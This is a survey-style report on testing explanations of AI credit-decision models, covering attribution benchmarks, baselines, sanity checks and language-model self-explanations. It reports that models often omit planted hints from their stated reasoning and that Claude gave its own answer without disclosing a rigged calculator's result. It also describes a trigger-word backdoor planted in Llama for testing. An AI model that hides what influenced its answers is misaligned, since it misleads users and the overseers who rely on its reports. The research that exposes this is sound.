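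Lee and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 inputs per network and repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the average squared error against the answer key, so zero is perfect. In the last column, the error is the average squared attribution to the irrelevant features.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interaction | Meaningful zero | OR | Irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
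| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 62.915 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.000 |

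Every method passed the weighted sum test but failed the cancellation test. Lee and colleagues think the first three methods failed because a cancellation in the hand-written network makes the rate of change zero. Both features then get no attribution, even though each had an effect that the other cancelled.

DeepLIFT's error of 62.9 came from a fault in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods. Captum applied a normalising step when explaining the final probabilities but not when explaining the raw scores behind them, the reverse of what DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended. When Lee and colleagues followed the recommendation, the error fell to zero. A lender therefore needs to test the software it has installed, even if the published method is sound.

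### Choices inside the answer key

Some of the errors in the table come from the answer key. Suppose the interaction network multiplies salary by 1 for younger clients and by 3 for older ones, and an older client has a salary of 2 units. The output is 6, compared with 0 for a younger reference client with no salary. The key attributes all 6 to salary and nothing to age, because it adds age first, while salary is still 0. The Shapley calculation averages over both orders and gives 4 to salary and 2 to age, so an exact Shapley value would count as an error on this test. The cancellation key also adds the features in a fixed order, so it has the same problem.

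KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as the sampling method, but its error is 0.470 versus 0.055 on cancellation and 0.352 versus 0.010 on OR. Lee and colleagues attribute the error to the linear model that KernelSHAP fits. With enough samples, though, that fit gives the exact Shapley values, so too small a sample is a more likely cause.

The answer key for the meaningful-zero test has a more serious flaw. Lee and colleagues say a good method should give a meaningful zero some attribution, but their key compares each feature with a reference value of zero, so any feature that equals zero gets no attribution. An error of 0.000 in that column is therefore no evidence that a method accounted for the meaningful zero.

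Even a model written by hand has no correct attribution until someone chooses a reference input and a rule for dividing joint effects among the features.

### How the reference input changes the ranking

In trained image classifiers, which method looks best can depend on the reference input. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. They replaced the deleted pixels with alternatives such as random noise, a single colour, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed sharply with the replacement, and it was just as unstable on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. A developer could probably make a preferred method rank first by choosing a replacement that favoured it.

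The instability can occur even in a simple model. Suppose a lender's risk score adds 1 point for each recent credit inquiry and 3 points for each missed payment, and an applicant has eight inquiries and two missed payments. Replacing each count with zero lowers the score by 8 points for inquiries and 6 for missed payments, so inquiries rank first. Reducing each count by one instead lowers the score by 1 point for inquiries and 3 for missed payments, so missed payments rank first.

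Picard and colleagues give a general proof for linear models. If the replacement is zero, methods that rank features by value times weight, including Integrated Gradients, score best. If the evaluator instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, they conclude that the best methods rank features by weight alone, largest first. The printed order is wrong, because such noise raises a feature on average, and raising a feature with a positive weight raises the output. Noise between −1 and 0 would give the stated result. With either range of noise, the best ranking no longer depends on the feature's own value, which is enough to change which method scores best.

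### Inputs unlike any in the training data

Covering a dog's head in a photograph with a grey patch produces an image unlike anything in the training set, so the model may react to the patch itself. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. Another example is an application that lists a loan older than the applicant's credit history. Picard and colleagues found that their classifiers often predicted a class with confidence even when the replacement pixels, which were supposed to contain no evidence, filled the whole image.

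They measured how much information each replacement removed by how far the model's raw class scores fell. They measured how unfamiliar the resulting image was by its distance from the nearest known example in the model's internal representation. The replacements that removed more information also produced more unfamiliar images, and none of the standard replacements did well on both measures.

Insertion rankings on ResNet50 depended much less on the choice of replacement than deletion rankings did, but this stability may not count in insertion's favour. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the replacement, so it favours whichever method gets back to a normal image fastest. Its rankings may be stable because they measure that speed whichever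 replacement is used.

Realistic replacements cause a different problem, because they can restore the evidence that was deleted. Picard and colleagues give the well-known example of a classifier that is meant to tell huskies from wolves but relies only on whether there is snow in the background. If image-generating software fills in the deleted background, it adds more snow. Similarly, if a credit model relies on income and the evaluator replaces an applicant's income with the typical income for their occupation, the estimate may barely change, and income will look unimportant.

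One proposal is to compute, for each model, an image that produces no activity in the layer just before the output. This image removed more information than the standard replacements and stayed closer to familiar images. But the method needs a neural network, and the tree-based models most lenders use have no such layer.

Text has the same difficulty, because a sentence with words cut out is rarely a normal sentence. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain et al., 2025), a toolkit for comparing explanations of text classifiers, therefore uses versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that partly mask each word, by an amount that depends on its attribution, instead of deleting whole words.

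### Checks that need no answer key

An older check avoids reference inputs by damaging the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied saliency maps, which display attributions as highlighted pixels. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. An explanation that describes what the model has learned should change in both tests.

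Guided Backpropagation produced maps that hardly changed when the model's weights were randomised. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using a model. Plain gradients passed the test. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. A bird was still visible in its map after several layers were randomised, so anyone judging by eye would have missed that the pattern of positive and negative attributions had lost all correlation with the original.

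This test can rule a method out but cannot show that it is right, since a map of random numbers would also change. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a great deal under randomisation and says this suggests they show what the model sees, but the test cannot support that conclusion. Failures also need careful interpretation, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the dataset, and that Guided Backpropagation passed on specially designed images containing more than one object.

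Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods, and Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) then tested the fidelity scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They borrowed their approach from psychology, where researchers check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results before asking what it measures. Using 10,000 small images and one classifier, they checked whether a score ranked explanation methods in the same order from image to image. They measured this consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest they found was 0.48, and some were below 0.1.

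They also found that deleting the most relevant pixels first ranked the methods in almost the opposite order to deleting the least relevant first. The edge detector was among the best performers when the least relevant pixels were deleted first, even though it uses no information about the classifier. They stress that one model can only illustrate what may go wrong. Still, averages over 10,000 images were very precise but a poor guide to which method was best for any one image, which matters for adverse action notices because each refused applicant gets one explanation.

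Hedström and colleagues automated this kind of check in a tool called MetaQuantus. It makes tiny changes to the input or the model, which should not change a fidelity score's results, and then disruptive changes, which should lower them. It averages four measures of whether this happens into a mark between 0 and 1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, pixel-flipping (a form of deletion) got 0.70 and faithfulness correlation 0.48.

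The second figure, for faithfulness correlation, is close to chance under these settings. With three explanation methods to rank, a score that returned random numbers would average about 0.5 on three of the measures and 0.33 on the other, for an overall mark of about 0.46. Even a high mark would not prove much, because a reliable score may still measure the wrong thing, as Hedström and colleagues note. All their experiments also used images.

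In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested eight metrics covering five properties on a dataset of wines and another of handwritten digits. The explanations they tested attribute a model's uncertainty to its features, which is slightly different from explaining its prediction. To test one of the properties, they raised the model's uncertainty by a controlled amount and checked whether the attributions responded. Most metrics ranked the methods consistently across inputs, a better result than Tomsett and colleagues had, but agreement between methods was low, and they concluded that no single metric is enough.

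Dhaini and colleagues found a similar result on movie reviews, where DeepLIFT did best on fidelity, Integrated Gradients on simplicity, and SHAP on plausibility. A single overall score would have hidden that the most plausible explanations were not the most faithful.

### True of the model and true of the world

An explanation method can describe a model perfectly and still mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) bases its criticism of the field on suppressor variables. A suppressor has no statistical association with the outcome, but it helps the model by removing noise from another feature.

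Suppose a lender records each applicant's bank balance and how much of it came from wages paid in the past few days. Recent wages raise the balance, but they are equally common among people who repay and people who default.

| Applicant | Repays? | Balance | Recent wages | Balance minus wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | £900 | £300 | £600 |
| B | Yes | £600 | £0 | £600 |
| C | No | £700 | £300 | £400 |
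| D | No | £400 | £0 | £400 |

A cut-off on the balance alone gets at most three of the four right. A model that subtracts recent wages from the balance and approves anyone with at least £500 left gets all four right. Recent wages are a suppressor here because subtracting them makes the balance a better predictor.

The model refuses applicant C. With B as the reference, C's balance contributes +£100 and C's wages contribute −£300, for a total difference of −£200. Having just been paid is the only factor that counted against C, so a refusal letter based on this attribution would give "recent wages" as the reason.

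The fidelity scores would not penalise the attribution. Changing C's wages to zero raises the result by exactly £300, as the attribution predicts, so infidelity is zero. Setting wages to zero for everyone makes the model approve C and reduces its accuracy from four out of four to three out of four. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses two-feature problems of this kind mathematically, and Haufe and colleagues cite it to argue that removal tests share the limitation of the methods they are meant to check. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), planted suppressors in artificial data and found that many popular methods performed poorly.

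These methods did nothing wrong. Fidelity concerns the model, and the model does subtract wages, so an explanation that left them out would be false. Pattern, an alternative that Haufe and colleagues favour, relates each feature separately to the model's output. Here it gives the balance a weight of 1 and wages a weight of 0. Those weights describe well which feature tracks repayment, but someone who used them to predict the model's output would wrongly expect a change in the wages figure to have no effect.

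The reply does not make the letter useful. If C waits until the £300 is spent and applies again, the balance will have fallen to £400 and the model will refuse again. The attribution described what happens when wages change and the balance stays at £700, a combination that none of the four applicants has. An auditor could be misled in a similar way. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from another feature, so an auditor can't tell from a non-zero attribution alone whether the model discriminates.

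The two kinds of benchmark would therefore score the same explanation differently. An attribution of −£300 to wages is correct under *XAI-Units*, which takes its answers from the model, but wrong by the standard of Haufe and colleagues, who take theirs from the data. A vendor's claim that a tool "passes ground-truth tests" means little until the vendor says whether the ground truth came from the model or the data.

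### From planted cases to a production model

Failing a well-designed constructed test is strong evidence against a method or its software, as the Captum fault showed, but passing one is much weaker evidence in favour. Haufe and colleagues accept that artificial benchmarks can only partly validate a method, because they cannot cover every realistic condition. Lee and colleagues say the results on their hand-written networks may not hold for real ones.

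Their own data suggest that this risk is real. They trained ordinary networks to perform the same tasks and repeated the tests. On cancelling features, Shapley value sampling had a much lower error than Integrated Gradients on the hand-written network (0.055 against 0.175), but a slightly higher error on the trained networks (0.068 against 0.060). Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so the rate of change drops to zero less often. Some of the error on the trained networks also arises because they learned the task imperfectly.

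Their image tests show that planting a pattern does not guarantee a known answer. When each shape tended to appear on a particular background, the classifiers learned to use the background, and a large part of the attribution fell there. An evaluator who assumed that the shape was the right answer would have marked down accurate explanations.

Tomsett and colleagues tried to construct correct saliency maps using very simple models, but gave up on the approach because the results did not show how the same methods and scores behaved on more complex models.

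A lender could narrow the gap by planting a rule in a copy of its own model. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". One version kept its normal abilities and still solved about half of a set of school maths problems. A second version, trained more aggressively, solved only 8%. Both responded to the trigger word every time.

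The best method removed each word in turn and measured the effect. It scored a perfect 1.00 for placing its attribution on the trigger word in the damaged model, but only 0.08 in the model that still worked normally, where none of the other four methods did better.

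## Intervening on language models to test their written explanations

A language model's written explanation of its own decision can make almost any kind of claim. For example, a model might write, "We declined the loan because debt payments exceed 35% of income, although a long employment history counted in the applicant's favour." This explanation gives a threshold and a direction for each factor, and suggests which factor mattered more. Reducing it to a list of features for an attribution score would leave the 35% threshold untested.

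The model may also have no access to the cause of its answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an error by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program to a user, Gemma misstated the range of numbers that one function returns. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had triggered the error, but Gemma would not necessarily identify them as the cause if asked.

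Some causes of a model's reply lie outside the conversation. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, connected this to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. A model explaining its reply has access only to the conversation, which doesn't include those training examples.

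Researchers therefore test explanations by experiment. They plant a cue in the input and check whether the explanation mentions it, edit the model's reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or check whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to altered inputs. In the examples below, a lender uses a language model both to decide applications and to write the reasons for its decisions.

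### Planting a cue

The evaluator runs each application through the model twice, once as it is and once with an added sentence such as "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one." If the added sentence turns an approval into a refusal, the evaluator checks whether the model's explanation for the refusal mentions it. The evaluator excludes applications where the sentence makes no difference. The score is the share of the remaining explanations that mention the added sentence.

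Young (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using six types of hint. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, reports that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of cases and the final answer in only 28.6%. Many products hide or shorten the chain of thought, so a loan officer may see only a final answer that leaves out the hint. However, the figures come from a keyword search, which does not distinguish "the manager's view settles it" from "the manager's view is irrelevant".

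The test dates from 2023, when Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a planted cue could influence models' answers without being mentioned in their explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They planted hints in questions and checked whether the models acknowledged relying on them in their chains of thought. Later papers cite different acknowledgement rates from this study. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* gives rates as low as 25% for some types of hint, while *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate below 20%. On either figure, the models usually did not mention the hint. The much higher rate in Young's chains of thought may reflect different models or the looser keyword test, so it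 is not good evidence of progress.

A single acknowledgment rate can also hide large differences between cues. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An evaluator who planted only misleading notes in loan files would have rated this model highly.

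The position of the cue also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) notes that earlier studies typically put the cue in the user's message. It also tests cues in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and in text returned by a software tool. In a lending product, these three places might hold the applicant's letter, the lender's policy and a credit bureau's report. A model that reports the letter's influence may not report the policy's.

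Language models often give different answers to the same input, so a chance change can look like the effect of a cue. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against treating single runs as definitive for this reason. Suppose a model refuses a borderline application in 70% of runs. If an evaluator runs it twice with no cue, the answer will change from approval to refusal 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). An evaluator who compared single runs with and without the cue would wrongly attribute such changes to the cue and mark the explanation down for not mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by collecting 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They count a change to the prompt as effective if it moves the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moves the rate by at most 15.

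### Editing the reasoning

In this test, the evaluator keeps the application unchanged and edits the model's chain of thought. Suppose the model writes: "Debt payments are 40% of income. The limit is 35%. The application fails." The evaluator can cut the text off after the first sentence and ask for a decision, change 40% to 20% and let the model continue, or reword the text without changing its meaning. If the decision depends on the reasoning, cutting the text off or changing the number should often change the decision, and rewording should not. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced this approach and tested it on Claude models.

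Newer models appear to need their written reasoning less. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Relatedly, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring the model than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Editing the written reasoning should therefore change fewer answers in future, at least on problems that a model can solve without it.

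Task difficulty matters for the same reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* injects errors into the reasoning and reports that the causal role of the text depends on how hard the task is. Comparing a debt ratio with a limit is very easy, so a capable model could probably do it without written reasoning. If cutting the reasoning doesn't change the decision, that shows only that the model did not need to write it down, and the text may still accurately describe what the model did internally.

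Removing steps from the written reasoning and inserting errors into it also test different things. Lanham and colleagues removed steps to test whether a model needs its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* distinguishes this from whether a wrong step constrains what the model writes next. For example, after the evaluator changes 40% to 20%, the model might write, "But the application gives the figure as 40%", and refuse as before. The answer still came from written reasoning, even though the planted error had no effect on it.

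*Lie to Me* cites a finding that a model's fidelity varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. A lender would therefore have to run these edits on its own applications. Researchers have also begun to check whether the fidelity metrics themselves are reliable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for doing this with chain-of-thought metrics, much as Hedström and colleagues did with attribution metrics.

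The method works only on text that comes before the answer. If the model decides first and writes the refusal letter afterwards, no edit to the letter can change the decision. Asking the model to reason first makes the test possible but adds some delay. The letter is still a separate text and may differ from the reasoning, as the gap in Young's results suggests.

### Predicting the model's other answers

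A letter written after the decision can still help a reader predict what the model would do with a slightly different application. This property is called simulatability. To test it, the evaluator gives a predictor, either a person or another language model, the original application, the decision and an altered application. The predictor guesses the new decision first without the letter and then with it. The evaluator then runs the altered application through the model to see which guesses were right.

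For example, the model refuses an applicant who earns £30,000, spends 40% of it on debt payments and has held the same job for six years. Its explanation is that debt payments exceed 35% of income.

| Altered application | Guess without explanation | Guess with explanation | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments 30% | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Income £45,000, debt payments still 40% | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
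| Ten years in the job | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Debt payments 30%, two months in the job | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Income £45,000, debt payments 20% | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The predictor gets three out of five right without the explanation and four out of five with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use two scores:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

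normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

The gain is 20 percentage points (80 minus 60) out of a possible 40, so the normalised gain is 50%. A score of 100% would mean that the explanation made every prediction right, zero that it did not help, and a negative score that it made the predictions worse. The 50% is a net figure, since the explanation corrected two guesses but spoiled one because it did not mention that the model also refuses people who have just started a job.

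Accuracy without the explanation must also be measured, because a predictor that gets 95% right with an explanation may have got 95% right without it if most of the decisions were obvious. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same before-and-after comparison, with altered questions about an unchanged text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to human predictors as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement can mislead when that room is small. If accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, the normalised gain is 40%, but a couple of lucky guesses in a hundred could produce it.

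Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on yes-or-no decisions. They drew 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The cases in each pair differed in one or two features, and both came from the dataset, which avoids the impossible cases that artificial changes can create. Five smaller language models acted as predictors.

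Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations (a model's explanations of its own answers) contain information about its behaviour, but the explanations left most of the wrong guesses uncorrected. Some of those were unavoidable because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have scored 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with the 35.6% and 34.9% that the explanations achieved.

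The averages also include some bad explanations. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for a very small Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and said it did so on the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Random variation probably accounts for some of the cases, since each model answered each question only once. Still, a lender that sends one letter per applicant cannot rely on a good average.

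In the income data, explanations were misleading more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had little effect. An auditor might have expected the opposite, because developers train models not to discriminate. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant features, and were not covering up bias. They base this conclusion on a task in which nobody gave the models a reason to hide anything.

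Results also vary by subject. Averaged over all the models, the normalised gain was 6.0% for moral dilemmas and 42.8% for diabetes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) similarly found that the fidelity of older models' explanations depended heavily on the model and the dataset. A vendor's score from medical data would therefore be a poor guide to the fidelity of explanations in lending.

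### Whether the model knows more than an observer

Any sensible explanation of a decision, such as a refusal, might improve predictions, whether or not it came from the model that made the decision. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another family's explanation |
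|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other families achieved 88% to 95% of the same benefit. An outsider who saw the application and the decision could therefore have written an explanation that provided most of that benefit. The outsider's explanation may still be true, because models trained on similar text probably weigh age or blood pressure in similar ways. But a lender's model might follow a less obvious rule, which would make an outsider's guess much less useful.

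Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged knowledge in another way and found none. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect either their own behaviour or the other model's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The two results can both be true, because the first concerns free-text explanations by models that include much larger ones, and the second concerns yes-or-no predictions after training. An advantage of two to four points could also be too small for the second experiment to detect. Either way, a lender has little reason to trust an explanation more because the model wrote it about itself.

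Results also depend on the choice of predictor. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write better open-ended explanations of their behaviour, and these explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's answer, which were often wrong. Strong predictors presumably had less to gain, because they could already infer much from the conversation. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the most capable available, so their gains might differ with stronger ones.

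A lender can find out how a particular change would affect a decision by running the altered application, without needing an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about their own test. Their automated system finds odd behaviour and tries 5 to 15 changes to the prompt to find the cause. This costs about $1 to $2 per case with Claude Opus 4.6 as the investigator, and cheaper models can do it for less than a tenth of that. At those prices, a lender could afford to check a sample of its refusals this way.

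### Whether leaving out a cue makes an explanation false

The test counts only applications that the model approved without the branch manager's note, so high debt was not enough for a refusal. Debt may still have been necessary, if the model would have approved a less indebted applicant despite the note. A letter that gives high debt as the reason and omits the note could then be true but incomplete. "High debt contributed to the refusal" could be true, but "we refused the application because of high debt" would mislead anyone who took it as the whole reason.

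A planted-cue score is therefore better evidence that explanations are incomplete than that they are false. To test for falsehood, an evaluator can ask the model whether it would have made the same decision without the note, then remove the note and rerun the application to check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen models this kind of question after planting cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". Models trained to predict the effects of other changes to their prompts did much better than untrained ones. The trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversation as an outside observer.

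Another objection is that planted cues are unusual. The manager's note is realistic enough, since loan files contain officers' opinions, but few files contain an irrelevant tip from a Stanford professor. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts (2026) that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Success with planted cues may therefore be weak evidence that explanations will reveal the varied influences on real decisions.

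Mayne and colleagues add that capable models increasingly ignore such cues. This is good for a product, but it leaves few changed answers for the test to score. A model might ignore every planted note and still misdescribe how it uses income. Mayne and colleagues prefer to vary the relevant features, which should always affect the decision. However, their data-based alterations miss the manager's note, because a dataset with columns for income and debt has no column for it.

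The gap helps to explain why one explanation can pass some tests and fail others. Suppose the manager's note prompts the model to write three sentences about debt, and those sentences lead it to refuse. The explanation passes the editing test because changing the debt figure in the reasoning reverses the decision, but it fails the planted-cue test because it never mentions the note. It may score well on a simulatability test that varies debt and income but leaves the note in the file, yet it will mislead the predictor if the test deletes the note. All of these results are correct, because the note influenced the model's written reasoning, which then determined the decision.

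### Turning internal activity into text

A model's written reasons may omit what happened inside it, so an evaluator might examine its internal workings instead. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the natural language autoencoder to describe activations in words. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. The trained autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

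These readouts can reveal things that the model's own text leaves out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the calculator's different result. The readouts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this. A user who had asked for the calculator's result would not have known that the model had given its own answer instead.

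The readouts also contain false statements. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that the training objective does not require a description to be accurate or even legible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text the model was processing, which further training did not reduce. General themes were more reliable than details. For example, a readout might correctly describe the text as being about Korean historical records but include a source that the text never mentions. Claims that recurred across neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading for themes and confirming any conclusion by another method.

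One way to test a readout is to edit it and check whether the model's output changes to match. While Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, a readout indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the readout to describe a mouse, converted the difference back into activations and added it to the model's own activations. Claude then produced the new ending about half the time. This is good evidence that the plan in the readout affected the output, although the low success rate suggests that the readout captured only part of the plan.

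Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether such tools help explain ordinary behaviour. They gave a predictor a conversation and asked whether a certain change to the prompt would alter what the model did. Its predictions did not improve when it had access to natural language autoencoders or to two other tools that read activations. The readouts usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the autoencoder, so they had no obvious motive to report that it performed poorly.

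The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden habit and asked an investigator to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that those tests were easier because the planted habit shows up as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. With natural behaviour, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part mattered. Loan refusals pose this harder problem, since the income, the debt and the note are all visible in the prompt.

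Lindsey reports that Anthropic nonetheless uses methods for translating internal activity into text as the basis of monitors that it runs in production, but that these methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Errors do less harm in monitoring than in explanation, because a false alarm takes up some of an investigator's time, whereas a false reason in a refusal letter misinforms the applicant. The methods also need access to a model's activations, which a lender that rents a closed model over the internet does not normally have.

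## Timing the explanation layer

Many explanation methods, like the fidelity tests described so far, run the model many times on altered inputs. In a deployed product, those extra runs cost money and can delay the decision. A rationale written by a language model avoids most of the extra runs but takes time to generate.

### What to time

An evaluator should measure two times from when a request arrives. Time to decision runs until the product can act on the model's output, and time to explanation runs until the explanation is complete.

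The gap between them can be large. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, describe a commercial guardrail, which is software that screens the messages going into and out of a language model. Protect checks for toxicity, sexism, privacy breaches and prompt injection (text that tries to take control of the model). It writes a label, "Passed" or "Failed", and then a short explanation. The product blocks or releases the message as soon as the label is complete, while the explanation is still streaming to a log or a user. These are its times for 1,024 text messages:

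| | Label | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 65 ms | 653 ms |
| Mean | 67 ms | 667 ms |
| Slowest 5% take at least (p95) | 74 ms | 940 ms |
| Slowest 1% take at least (p99) | 77 ms | 1,100 ms |
| Maximum | 134 ms | 1,260 ms |

The full response, which includes the explanation, takes ten times as long as the label alone (653 ms rather than 65 ms), but the explanation does not delay the decision. The p99 is 18% above the median for the label and 68% above it for the full response, probably because some explanations are much longer than others. When Avinash and colleagues compared Protect with rival guardrails, they stopped the output after two tokens (word fragments), and the median was 26 ms. Protect's latency could therefore be accurately reported as 26, 65 or 653 ms, depending on how much of the output is timed.

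Tail latency matters because people make many requests. A loan officer who opens 50 explanations a day has about a 40% chance of getting at least one of the slowest 1%. A mean can hide these long waits while overstating the usual one. Protect took a median of 105 ms and a mean of 145 ms to label an audio message, but 5% of messages took more than 320 ms.

Throughput is the number of explanations the system can produce per second. The cost per explanation is the hourly price of the hardware divided by the number of explanations it produces in an hour. Some methods also have a one-off training cost, which the evaluator should report separately and then spread over the expected number of explanations.

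### A timing protocol

The evaluator can measure the latency that the explanation layer adds by sending the same requests through the same hardware with the layer off and then on, and taking the difference for each request. Subtracting one run's p99 latency from the other's does not work, because the slowest requests without the layer may not be the slowest with it.

*XAI-on-RAN* (2025) measured how long a model inside a mobile phone network took to run with and without explanations. It took 5 ms without them and 8.1 ms with the paper's own explanation method, which kept it within a 10 ms limit. SHAP would have brought the total to about 20 ms, even with only 16 samples. But the researchers timed SHAP offline, so the estimate leaves out any competition for the processor in the live system.

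Competition for the server can add more delay than computing the explanation does. Suppose a server receives 100 applications a second at random moments and spends an average of 5 ms on each, so it is busy half the time. The standard formula for a single queue with random processing times gives an average of 10 ms per application, including the wait. If the explanation layer adds 3 ms of work on the same server, the server is busy 80% of the time and the average rises to 40 ms. The added delay is 30 ms, but a test on an idle machine would show only 3 ms. The evaluator should therefore replay traffic at the product's expected peak rate.

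Evaluations should report cold starts separately, because the first request after a restart may have to wait while the software loads the explainer and the reference data. Benchmarks often discard these early runs, which is reasonable for a service that runs continuously. But a small lender whose cloud software shuts down between applications may have several cold starts a day.

A timing report should state the number of requests, since a p99 from 1,000 requests depends on about the ten slowest. It should also state the hardware, the batch size, the number of samples and reference rows, and whether the times include network latency.

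### Ratios, batches and network time

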